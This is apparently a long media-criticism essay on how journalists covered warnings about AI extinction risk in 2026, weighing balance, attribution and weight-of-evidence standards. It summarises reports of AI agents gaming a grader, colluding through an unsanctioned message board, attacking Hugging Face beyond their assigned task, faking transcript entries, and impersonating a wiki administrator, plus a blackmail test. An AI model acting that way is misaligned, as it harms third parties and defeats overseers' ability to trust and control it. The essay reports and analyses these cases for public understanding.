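Chabria, as quoted by Ottenheimer, told readers that more than 1,000 industry leaders had signed a letter "calling for a slow down", and used this to support a pause. The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked only for the means to slow AI development if necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired it for separating the groundwork for a later intervention from a call to intervene now. Ottenheimer is right that Chabria misdescribed the letter, and the mistake was common. Notebookcheck also made it in the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, although the article's first sentence includes the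 words "if necessary".

But Ottenheimer then misdescribes the letter himself, writing that its signatories "say they want no pause". Signatories may want a pause even if their joint letter doesn't ask for one. On 12 September, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that the two chief executives had publicly changed position. One of them, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter in July. Their change of position doesn't make Chabria's sentence accurate, because it was about what the letter said. Ottenheimer also finds it odd that Chabria relied on executives she distrusts, but an admission from someone with a reason to deny it is often the best evidence available.

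Her account of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face has worse errors. She says that earlier AI products that "knew they were doomed" left behind a secret message board, that the model had been using it, and that thousands of small AIs colluded. The best source on the message board is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of what the models did and wrote.

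OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents (copies of its models working on their own) on hacking exercises that each was supposed to solve alone. Some exercises were impossible because the test's designers had made mistakes. Agents stuck on these found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Together they looked for a way to fool the program they thought would mark their work, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the marking worked. METR thinks finding these clues was a stronger motive than stealing the answers, which OpenAI's first account had stressed.

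| In Chabria's column | In METR's report |
|---|---|
| "previous AI products" | Agents that OpenAI started in several batches, many of them running at the same time |
| "knew they were doomed" | Many had impossible exercises, and some had little of their computing budget left |
| "thousands of little AI's" | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| "secret" | "unsanctioned" |

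Ottenheimer says Chabria merged this incident with another, which different researchers made public on 4 September. In that second incident, agents that most likely came from OpenAI left 18,000 posts on an old wiki for German programmers. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes the researchers' finding that on 26 May the agents began to pose as the wiki's administrator, using a Cyrillic letter that looks almost the same as the Latin one in his username. The two incidents are easy to confuse because both involved message boards and agents attributed to OpenAI, but someone who read only Chabria's sentence could not have known that there were two.

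Chabria exaggerated METR's account into a story of dying machines and their heirs, but Ottenheimer goes too far when he says that she "invented" the idea of doomed models passing on what they knew. According to METR, the agent that set up the message board gave a dossier of its research to another agent, which METR calls its successor. Others looked for agents that had little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but could help the "collective". Some agents set up "trip-wires" to send information to the board after they had stopped running.

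For the same reason, Ottenheimer is wrong to dismiss a comment by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as evolutionary biology applied to log files. Chabria quoted Yampolskiy as saying that agents "sometimes accepted risks to individual instances" for a larger objective, and METR's researchers, who read the logs, described much the same thing. Ottenheimer's better complaint is that Chabria presented Yampolskiy as a neutral observer, when readers needed to know that Yampolskiy considers catastrophe almost certain.

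Chabria also quoted Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, who called the models "basically nation-state-level hackers". Ottenheimer replies that state hackers keep their access for months and hide who they are, and that Khoja has no experience of investigating intrusions. The July attack lasted about three days and doesn't prove Khoja's comparison, although the agents did run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and move through its systems. But Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, had reported in June that an international alliance of intelligence agencies shared the campaigners' worry and expected such capabilities within months. If Chabria had quoted the agencies, Ottenheimer would have had to answer their assessment instead of questioning Khoja's experience.

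He is wrong about the documentation. He writes that a state operation leaves behind a file with a timeline, an inventory of tools and an incident record, and that the Hugging Face incident "has none of that". But METR's report gives a sequence of events, describes the agents' tools and links to a technical timeline that Hugging Face published.

Another of Chabria's sources, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that models were "doing felonies by themselves". Ottenheimer objects that a felony requires a defendant, but an unsolved burglary is still a felony. The problem is the phrase "by themselves", which leaves out whether anyone at OpenAI was legally responsible. Russell also said that models persuade people to kill themselves, and Ottenheimer notes that the column lists no cases. Chabria could have cited court files from the lawsuits that bereaved parents have brought against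 chatbot companies, which would have shown readers that these were allegations.

Readers could at least see that those claims belonged to Khoja and Russell. "We are out of time, folks" is Chabria's own claim, and it is more certain than anything from Khoja, the expert she relied on, who had used phrases such as "reasonable chance" and "we are not sure". A columnist is entitled to be more certain than her source, but she should explain why she is. Chabria's earlier column, *Wipe out a 'civilization'?*, makes a similar shift within one sentence. The sentence begins with Anthropic's announcement that it would not release a new model and ends with the statement that the model can hack "just about any computer system, no matter how secure", and a reader can't tell whether that last claim is the company's or the columnist's.

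Ottenheimer's most serious charge is that the column quotes no engineer, no incident responder and no statement or document from "the accused". He names AI as the accused, but OpenAI is the party a reporter can contact for comment. The company's technical report was 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and had already been public for more than a week.

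Reading the documents would have helped both Chabria's argument and OpenAI's. They show that broken exercises set off much of the cheating, which makes the agents seem less sinister. They also show that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained entries the agents had faked. These last two findings are more disturbing than a message board for the doomed, and readers can look them up.

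Ottenheimer correctly reports that METR's investigators used $400,000 of OpenAI's credits and OpenAI's own model for their analysis. METR disclosed both facts, but he also leaves something out, which is METR's statement in the same passage that it took no payment. METR further discloses that OpenAI could redact confidential details, and that the investigators' wish not to discourage other companies from inviting scrutiny affected some drafting and redaction decisions. This dependence probably made the report gentler on OpenAI, so it is a weak reason to think the report alarmist.

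The comparison with satanic cults fails on the most important point, the evidence. Lanning looked for evidence of the murders and found none, whereas both the victim and OpenAI confirmed the break-in. The comparison suits forecasts of extinction better, because the evidence for them is largely argument and experts may rely on one another. Lanning advised investigators to be neither believers nor disbelievers, which is good advice for both Ottenheimer and Chabria.

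Other writers kept closer to the evidence. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) attributed the figures to METR and called the message board "unsanctioned", though it reported the three-day attack as lasting six days. Huo's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (NPR, 2026) used the phrase "some researchers worry", which attributes the judgement to the researchers. The specialist press was less restrained. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* used "colluded" in its headline and "secret message board" in its text, so Chabria need not have taken her vocabulary from the AI safety movement.

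Opinion writers can also stay undecided. In *AI bots are busting loose*, the columnist Clarence Page (2026) wondered how "rogue" the agent really was, since it seemed to have done "only what it was designed to do". His doubt was useful, but his guess was wrong, because Hugging Face was not one of the practice targets OpenAI had given the agents to hack. In another column that month, Page (2026) wrote that people "can't even agree what those threats might be".

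### *The AI Doc*

A film-maker who appears in his own film is visibly a participant. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026, follows Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher is about to become a father and is frightened of AI, so he asks people with very different views what to expect. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts "abrupt extermination"; critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender; enthusiasts; and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

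In her Techdirt review, *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes that the film "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". She also quotes several other reviewers who thought Roher was too gentle with the people he interviewed. The easiest way to judge this criticism is to look at the answers he accepted.

Roher asked Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, whether it was true that nobody had taught the model in Anthropic's test to use blackmail. Ladish replied that "it learned to do that on its own." This is true in the sense that Anthropic had not set out to train the model to blackmail people. But the researchers had built a scenario that left the model few other options, and Weiss-Blatt says they went through hundreds of prompts to get the result. Roher could have brought out much of this by asking what else the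 model could have done.

Connor Leahy, who campaigns for a long halt to AI development, told Roher that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false and lists the laws that already apply to AI, including those on competition, employment, privacy and consumer protection. Her list shows that AI is subject to law, but it doesn't refute the comparison, because most of those laws also apply to sandwich shops, which normally have to satisfy food inspectors as well. Nobody has properly tested Leahy's slogan, and Roher should have asked him what he was counting as regulation.

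The journalist Karen Hao, a critic of the AI companies, said in the film that data centres could put people at risk of running out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt replies that in Maricopa County, Arizona, data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses used 29 billion. A county total can't rule out a shortage in one town. Still, Hao had already corrected a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500, so a careful interviewer would have asked about her claim in the film. Roher seems to have been as deferential to a critic of present harms as to people who expect extinction, which looks more like weak interviewing than a plan to spread panic.

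The film's ending is harder to excuse. It closes with a call to action from Tristan Harris and a code that viewers can scan to reach a campaign website. According to Weiss-Blatt, the Future of Life Institute gave Harris's organisation $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. She also says the producers chose AI as their subject after Harris approached them and they watched his presentation about it. A documentary may campaign, but Weiss-Blatt says this one presents Harris as standing between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. Viewers can't judge that portrayal without knowing about the grant and his part in the film's origins.

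Weiss-Blatt's charge of false balance is less convincing. She objects to seeing Yudkowsky, whom she calls the author of a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. But false balance depends on which of them has the better evidence, and comparing their CVs doesn't show that. She ends her review by saying in her own voice that China's progress in AI is "far more concerning than anything featured in this film", and gives no argument for ranking the dangers that way.

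### Calling the danger unreal

Writers who dismiss the danger can stop being neutral witnesses in the same ways. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) called the coverage of Coxon a misdirection from "a much deadlier reality", the failure of public regulators. Ten days later, Bode wrote that the press had told the public software had "human-level awareness" and was about to kill everyone, and called this "not true".

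Coxon had made neither claim. He had told CBS that AI was safe to use today, and he feared a loss of control over later systems. Bode attributes to him a "documentably false" belief that software has become sentient, escaped, begun to improve itself and started to contemplate killing everybody. These are four separate claims. Agents really had escaped from a closed test in July. Coxon's warning does not depend on whether any software is conscious. And nobody could document in September 2026 that extinction would not happen by the end of the decade.

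When Bode wrote "not true", he made a forecast of his own, with no more evidence than Coxon had given for the opposite. He could have written that Coxon offered very little evidence, which would have been accurate and damaging enough. Bode does not pretend to be neutral, and his articles are clearly not news reports. But like Chabria, he misstated what his subjects had said, and a reader who hadn't followed the story would not have noticed.

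### The case for taking sides

There is a respectable case for journalism that takes a side. In the 1890s Ida B. Wells campaigned against lynching in the American South and did not claim to be neutral between the mobs and their victims. A century later Martin Bell, who had reported on the war in Bosnia for the BBC, called for a "journalism of attachment" that cares as well as knows. Both thought a detached tone could misrepresent an atrocity by making it sound like a dispute.

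These examples support a passionate columnist less than they may seem to. Wells took many of her figures from white-owned newspapers so that her opponents could not accuse her of inventing them. Her commitment made her more careful with documents. She was also writing about killings that had already happened. The philosopher Avishai Margalit reserves the term "moral witness" for someone who has seen suffering caused by evil, usually at some personal risk. A reporter can be that kind of witness to a wrongful arrest or to a family's grief after a suicide, but nobody can yet be one to extinction by AI.

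The historian Rutger Bregman makes a different argument for alarm, based on who has been right so far. *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) contrasts critics who sounded reasonable but kept wrongly predicting that AI would stall with a small group who sounded insane but kept being right. Bregman used to side with the critics and thought that young researchers working on the danger were wasting their talent. His argument implies that a reporter who prefers moderate-sounding sources will understate the danger, because a moderate tone is not evidence of accuracy.

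Bregman is right about AI's progress. The critics who said it would not get any better were badly wrong, and reporters who kept quoting them without mentioning this did their readers a disservice. But a good record of predicting AI's abilities is only limited evidence about whether AI will kill people, because that also depends on how governments, companies and the systems themselves behave. A reader could also accept everything Bregman says about the two groups and conclude that the best response is calm and quick regulation rather than panic.

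Detached prose can mislead readers about how serious an incident was. METR's investigators say they edited their report's emphasis and tone, among other things, after feedback from OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions, and companies often comment on such reports before publication. Even so, a reader who takes the report's measured tone as a sign that the incident was minor may be responding partly to the preferences of the company under investigation.

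One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, handled this problem well by keeping her opinions separate from the joint report she had signed. She published them the same week in an essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the incident "absolutely wild" and a warning shot that might be the last. The essay includes a note that the opinions are hers and not those of her employer or fellow investigators. Readers can still use the report if they reject her alarm, and can turn to the essay for how one investigator felt if they find the report too detached.

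### Open and concealed departures

Cotra departed from neutrality openly, because readers could see where her evidence ended and her opinion began. Roose did much the same by writing in the first person and publishing his transcript. Chabria was also open about her alarm. She wrote under a headline saying that readers should be terrified, and few people expect neutrality from a newspaper columnist. But she concealed, probably without meaning to, that the letter contained no request for a slowdown and that the message board was not the wiki. Labelling a piece as opinion alerts readers to the writer's judgement but doesn't help them notice factual mistakes.

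When a reporter states a source's claim without attributing it, readers can easily miss the departure from neutrality because they assume that the reporter has not taken a side. They are more likely to notice it in a column, where they expect the writer to argue.

Readers also don't always see the label that marks a column as opinion. ArcaMax, a syndication site, ran Chabria's earlier column in its politics section under the small heading "Op Eds". Someone who sees only one sentence of it on social media, such as the one about hacking almost any computer, sees neither heading and may well take it for a news report.

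## What do objectivity standards ask when experts disagree about the future?

The best-known ethics code in American journalism does not require reporters to give both sides of a dispute equal space, and it contains no guidance on forecasts. So journalists must work from general principles when reporting that some experts expect AI to kill everyone and others find the idea absurd.

### What the codes require

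The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) borrowed the first version of its code of ethics from the American Society of Newspaper Editors in 1926. The version in force when Jacob Coxon resigned, SPJ (2014), does not include the word "objectivity". "Balance" appears only in advice about avoiding harm, such as weighing a suspect's right to a fair trial against the public's right to know.

Several principles in the SPJ code apply to extinction warnings. Under the code, journalists should verify information before releasing it, which is possible for a quotation or a test result but not for a forecast. They should identify sources clearly enough for the public to judge their "reliability and motivations", and label advocacy and commentary. They should also take "special care not to misrepresent or oversimplify" when promoting, previewing or summarising a story, which covers headlines and the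 first seconds of a broadcast. SPJ describes the code as a guide and notes that the First Amendment rules out legal enforcement.

SPJ's members approved a revised code in early October 2026, with 93 percent in favour, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). AI was a main reason for the revision, but the drafters were thinking of journalists' own use of it. Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, quotes one of them, Chris Roberts, on how news organisations use and sometimes misuse AI. The August draft did not mention AI by name because the committee feared the term would date the code, as CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reported. The draft holds journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used". That covers a reporter who lets a chatbot write a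 story, but it gives little guidance to one who has to quote a prediction of catastrophe.

The Associated Press similarly emphasises how journalists use AI. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* quotes its rule that staff may experiment with ChatGPT but "do not use it to create publishable content". The agency's stylebook also advises on covering AI, and warns against attributing human characteristics to it. That warning would help a reporter avoid writing that a model "wanted" something, but not decide how to report a 10 percent chance of extinction. The Reuters principles, which date from 1941, require independence and freedom from bias in general terms. The Objective found that journalism organisations had issued no consistent standards for covering generative AI.

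The BBC has a more specific rule for disagreements. It promises "due impartiality", where "due" means adequate and appropriate to the subject, so its journalists need not give all views equal time. In a 2018 note on climate change, the BBC told staff that they did not need an outright denier for balance, just as they would not need someone to deny a football result. The same year Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, ruled against a BBC radio programme because its presenter had not sufficiently challenged a former chancellor's false claims about the climate. Both decisions relied on findings that a journalist could look up, and no such findings exist for the chance that AI will kill everyone.

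American networks have no comparable duty. The fairness doctrine, a federal rule, required broadcasters to air contrasting views on controversial issues until regulators abolished it in 1987.

### Equal room, attribution or weight of evidence

Under the balance norm, reporters must present "legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides" and give them roughly equal attention, a definition that Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) take from Entman in *Balance as bias*. Balance works well for a dispute about values, such as whether a town should sell a park, but badly when reporters use it as a substitute for checking who is right.

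Journalists also have to decide how many sides the debate has. A story that sets "AI will kill us" against "AI is overhyped" leaves out people who think extinction is unlikely but worth spending a great deal of money to prevent, and people who think today's systems are already both powerful and harmful.

A reporter can instead state who said what without judging who is right, as Tuchman's reporter did with the senator and the missiles. This has some advantages in covering AI. For example, reporters who wrote "Anthropic says" in July 2026 had nothing to correct when the company changed its account of the break-ins in September. But "accurate is not a synonym for true", as the communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody puts it, and a faithfully quoted claim can still be wrong.

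Journalists disagree about how much to trust a claim they attribute to a source. Jasmine Sun, who covers AI for *The Atlantic*, told The Objective that Dario Amodei believes his prediction that half of white-collar jobs will disappear, but that this "doesn't mean he's right". Ed Zitron told the same publication that AI companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you". Both could be correct, since a person can sincerely believe a claim they have an incentive to make, but neither remark helps a reader judge whether the jobs will disappear.

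In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) fairly complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". But Jones overstates the case by writing that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a trend Amodei cited in September as a reason for slowing down.

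Reporting only who made a claim is least useful when the public has already heard it. Tom Rosenstiel, who advised SPJ on its revision, told CJR that the press is now "less of a gatekeeper and more of an annotator". Coxon's post had more than 100 million views, so a story that only repeated it would have added very little.

Dunwoody proposes an alternative in Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*. She defends the older norms because journalists rarely have the time or expertise to determine what is true. She advises reporters to keep quoting people accurately and including more than one view, but also to tell readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion currently lies. Without that information, she argues, people take a balanced story to mean that no one knows what is true.

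Her example also concerns a forecast of catastrophe. In October 2005 the journal *Science* published an article by Richard Kerr on whether melting polar ice could shut down the exchange of warm and cold water in the Atlantic, which would drastically chill Europe. Kerr included scientists who thought a shutdown should remain a major worry, but made clear that most of the experts, who had met in Aspen that summer, expected the circulation to slow but not collapse.

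Weight-of-evidence reporting can therefore work for predictions if the experts have evidence to weigh. The scientists in Aspen had data about an ocean, but estimates of extinction from AI are personal judgements. They run from 99 percent to almost zero, and the 5 percent median in the large 2023 survey hides much of that spread. A reporter who describes the spread tells readers about the weight of opinion, which is worth knowing but is different from the weight of evidence. Kohl, Kim and colleagues, in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, studied the method as a remedy for stories that set a strongly supported claim against a poorly supported one. Extinction forecasts do not fit that description, because neither the high nor the low ones are much better supported than the other.

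The result also depends on who counts as an expert, and Ball and Axios disagree about how far to trust industry insiders. If one reporter asked laboratory staff and another asked cognitive scientists, both could follow Dunwoody's advice and still tell readers opposite things. Reporters should therefore at least say whom they asked.

News coverage may even change what experts pay attention to. Dunwoody cites a study of papers in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Those that *The New York Times* covered later received almost 75 percent more citations in scientific journals than similar papers it had not covered.

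### How balance misled readers about climate change

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from Boykoff and Boykoff. They searched four leading American newspapers, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, for stories about global warming published from 1988 to 2002. Excluding opinion pieces, they found 3,543 stories and read a random sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

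| Treatment of human influence on warming | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave human and purely natural causes roughly equal attention | 179 | 52.7% |
| Presented both views but stressed human influence | 120 | 35.3% |
| Presented both views but stressed doubt about human influence | 21 | 6.2% |
| Presented only the case for human influence | 20 | 5.9% |

Climate scientists were far less divided than this. *Media Influences* cites a 2004 study in *Science* of 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 that mentioned climate change in their abstracts. None explicitly disputed that climate change was real and driven by people. Some of the papers may have taken no position, but a real split among specialists would surely have produced some open dissent.

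Only 21 of the newspaper articles favoured the doubters. Most of the distortion came from reporters who tried to be fair by giving both views equal attention.

The most useful finding for anyone reporting on AI is when the coverage changed. In 1988 and 1989, the great majority of articles stressed human influence. In 1990, most were balanced, although the scientists had not changed their minds. By then, a small group of sceptics had become regular sources, and politicians were arguing over what to do. Government officials, who often cited the sceptics, had replaced scientists as the sources reporters cited most.

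Industry groups later tried to exploit the habit of balance. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, people from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed recruiting scientists who shared the industry's views and training them in public relations. They budgeted $600,000 for media, and one of their measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

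Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles about what to do about global warming, and found that 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent courses of action. They count this as bias too, saying scientists agreed that governments should impose compulsory measures immediately. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they conflate scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is sound, because scientists can tell voters how much the planet will warm, but whether to force companies to cut emissions also depends on who would pay and how much people today should sacrifice for later generations.

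The study also judges articles from 1990 by much the same standard as articles from 2002. The United Nations' panel of climate scientists did not find a "discernible" human influence on the climate until the mid-1990s, so a balanced article was less misleading in 1990 than in 2002. Neither weakness undermines the study's criticism of the later articles on human influence, which make up much of the sample.

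### Is the press repeating that mistake with AI?

In *The media reckons with AGI*, a December 2024 prediction for Nieman Lab, Shakeel Hashim argued that journalists responded poorly after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about man-made climate change in 1988, and "peddled both-sidesism" for decades. He feared that they were making the same mistake with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. He wanted newsrooms to stop dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt, cover AI much more and examine what a world with AGI should look like. The article discloses that he was grants director at Tarbell and editor of Transformer, so he was also asking for more of the kind of coverage his employer funds.

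Hashim's view of AGI has held up better than that of the journalists he describes as rolling their eyes, because AI has advanced very quickly since he wrote. He also conceded that people who expected AGI soon "could be wrong", while many of the critics made no similar concession about their own view.

His climate history is less accurate. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, newspapers covered Hansen's warning promptly, and balance became the norm only after politicians and organised sceptics gave reporters an opposing side to quote. If the press repeated that failure with AI, it would take the warnings seriously at first and less seriously once the subject became partisan.

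A bigger problem with the analogy is that false balance requires evidence that strongly favours one side. In 1988 scientists could measure the carbon dioxide in the air and explain how it traps heat. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the chance that a future AI system will kill everyone. Quoting a well-informed sceptic about extinction is therefore not false balance, and leaving out all the sceptics gives readers a false impression that experts agree. But quoting someone who denies that AI systems have broken into other companies' computers would be false balance, because the companies themselves have confirmed the break-ins.

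Industry interests also differ between climate and AI. Oil-industry groups planned to spread doubt about a danger from their own product. The heads of several leading AI companies are instead raising alarm about theirs, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells them chips, describes the risks as overblown. A journalist who learned from climate coverage to distrust the industry's position would first have to decide which of these views represents the AI industry.

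A better case for Hashim's conclusion doesn't require consensus. Editors cover a hurricane that has a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a city, and a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would matter far more. But anyone could demand attention by naming a large enough disaster, so editors still have to ask what reasons the speaker has. With AI, they have many reasons to examine, including the experiments and the break-ins.

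CNN had made a similar complaint in its media newsletter on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its 22-word statement on extinction. It said that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline" and that some major ones had not put an article about it on their homepages. It compared this to the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when newsrooms followed the virus but did not grasp how serious it was until it had upended the world.

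The pandemic shows how slowly newsrooms can react to something unfamiliar, but it differs from warnings about future harm from AI because doctors already had patients to examine and deaths to count by early 2020. The newsletter ends with Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, asking whether anyone still needs proof that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war. Reporters do need that proof, and a newsletter about journalism should not have suggested otherwise.

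Existential risk appeared in about 7 percent of the articles from 2022 to 2024 that reported any harm from AI. Counting articles cannot settle whether that was too little, because the answer depends partly on how likely extinction is, and experts disagree about that.

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Yascha Mounk instead complains that some writers who dismiss AI know too little about it. Mounk cites a *New Yorker* essay by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and admitted never having used ChatGPT. A writer who has never used AI can still describe how it affects other people, but is badly placed to judge what it can do.

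### "Doomsday warning" and "hoax"

By September 2026, American television was treating AI risk as urgent. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. On Monday morning, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown, "saying humanity itself is at risk". She asked Josh Tyrangiel, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, how worried people should be. "Extremely worried," he said, and described the attack on Hugging Face.

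The same day, President Trump wrote six posts on the subject. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, quotes one calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

David Muir then opened ABC's *World News Tonight* by reporting that Trump was "rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI, even as" three competing companies agreed that a slowdown was needed. The quotations from both broadcasts come from Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), which dates Muir's broadcast to 15 September. The column accuses the networks of wanting to scare viewers with "Forecasts, not facts."

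Fox is partly right. Extinction is a forecast, and nobody who makes it has a record that viewers can check, as a weather forecaster does. The word "doomsday" also went beyond some of what Amodei had written. In the passage the Associated Press quoted, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but people would survive it. And because Tyrangiel was a fellow journalist, viewers learned from his answer how worried he was, but very little about what experts thought.

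But competing chief executives had asked to slow down, which was both a fact and news. The attack on Hugging Face was also a fact. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump assured an audience of technology executives that "the robots will not be taking over". That was also a forecast, so Fox's objection applies to him as much as to Guthrie.

The clearest fault in the ABC broadcast, which the quoted part of Fox's column does not mention, is that it misidentified a source. Muir told viewers that "a former AI researcher" had warned of a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans in a decade. The figure was Hubinger's, and he still worked at Anthropic. Muir seems to have merged him with Coxon. SPJ's code is much clearer about this than about tone, since it calls on journalists to verify information and identify sources. Viewers would judge an estimate differently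 if they knew it came from an employee of a company that was preparing to sell shares.

Applied to the same news, the three rules would have produced different openings:

- **Equal room:** "The heads of three AI companies say AI development must slow down. President Trump says the danger is a hoax."
- **Attribution without judgement:** "President Trump today called warnings about AI a hoax. Over the weekend, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development."
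- **Weight of evidence:** "OpenAI's models really did attack another company in July. Researchers disagree widely about whether future AI could wipe out humanity, though many think there is some chance. President Trump calls the danger a hoax."

The openings that follow the equal-room and attribution standards are accurate and nearly identical, and neither helps viewers decide whom to believe. Muir's version was less neutral than either. He introduced the companies' view with "even as" and the 10 percent figure with "even after", which suggested that Trump was being unreasonable but gave viewers no evidence of it.

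A hoax is a deliberate deception, so by using the word Trump makes a claim about the present that reporters can investigate. Hubinger and Coxon could be badly mistaken about the future without deceiving anyone. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right that it would, they had a strong reason not to invent the danger. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, an article for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) agrees with Trump that the fears are hysterical but thinks the networks are helping AI companies to get regulation that would serve them.

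Bonilla praises CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. That is a reasonable aim when the question is whether to slow down, but a poor one when the question is whether the July attack took place.

No single rule suits the whole story, because it contains several kinds of claim:

| Claim | Suitable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attacked Hugging Face | State it as fact | OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed it |
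| The warnings are a hoax | Weigh the evidence | Reporters can look for signs of deception |
| AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade | Attribute it, with the speaker's reasons and the range of other estimates | Nobody can check it yet |
| Companies should slow down | Give room to several views | It depends on values and on guesses about China as well as on evidence |

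News agencies already mix the rules, though they differ on where to apply each one. Trump compared the AI warnings to those about climate change. Agence France-Presse, in a story carried as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), noted that he had dismissed climate change "in the face of scientific evidence". The Associated Press wrote only that he "also called" it a hoax. Agence France-Presse was right to add those words about climate change and to leave them out about extinction from AI, where the evidence could not support them.

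### When politicians become the two sides

In the passages of Muir's broadcast that Fox quotes, the disagreement is between President Trump and three chief executives. AI researchers who doubt the extinction argument, such as Melanie Mitchell, do not appear in those passages. Viewers could easily have concluded that Trump alone disagreed with everyone who understood AI.

Party politics narrowed the dispute further. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and his adviser David Sacks had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Basu observed that the president was rewriting a long and complex debate in "partisan grammar". A reporter who answers such a charge by asking a Democrat for comment satisfies the balance norm, but the story becomes about which party is to blame, as Bennett's indexing hypothesis would predict.

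The parties were not divided in this way. The headline of Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) describes the calls for regulation as bipartisan, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, had voiced alarm only days earlier. Complaints about alarmist coverage also came from outside the right. Bode, a critic of the technology companies, made much the same complaint as Fox. A story that sets Democrats against Republicans leaves out both Cruz and Bode.

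Two reviews of the coverage suggest that it was more heated than helpful. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), an episode of a public radio programme about journalism, described the debate as "feverish". Hugh Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a column for *The Irish Times*, found that the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". No reporter could have told Linehan whether AI will kill everyone, but one could have asked Hubinger how he arrived at his figure, put his reasons to Mitchell, and told readers exactly where the two disagreed.

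## Does the coverage change what people believe?

Some critics fear that news about extinction makes people overlook the harm AI already does. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown. Two days later, Natasha Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against those harms, citing mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms.

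The argument dates back to at least 2023, when an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Emily Bender repeated her version of it to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Not everyone on the left agrees. On the same day as Lennard's article, Futrelle (2026) drew the opposite lesson in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, telling readers of *The Nation* that they should be afraid and regulate aggressively.

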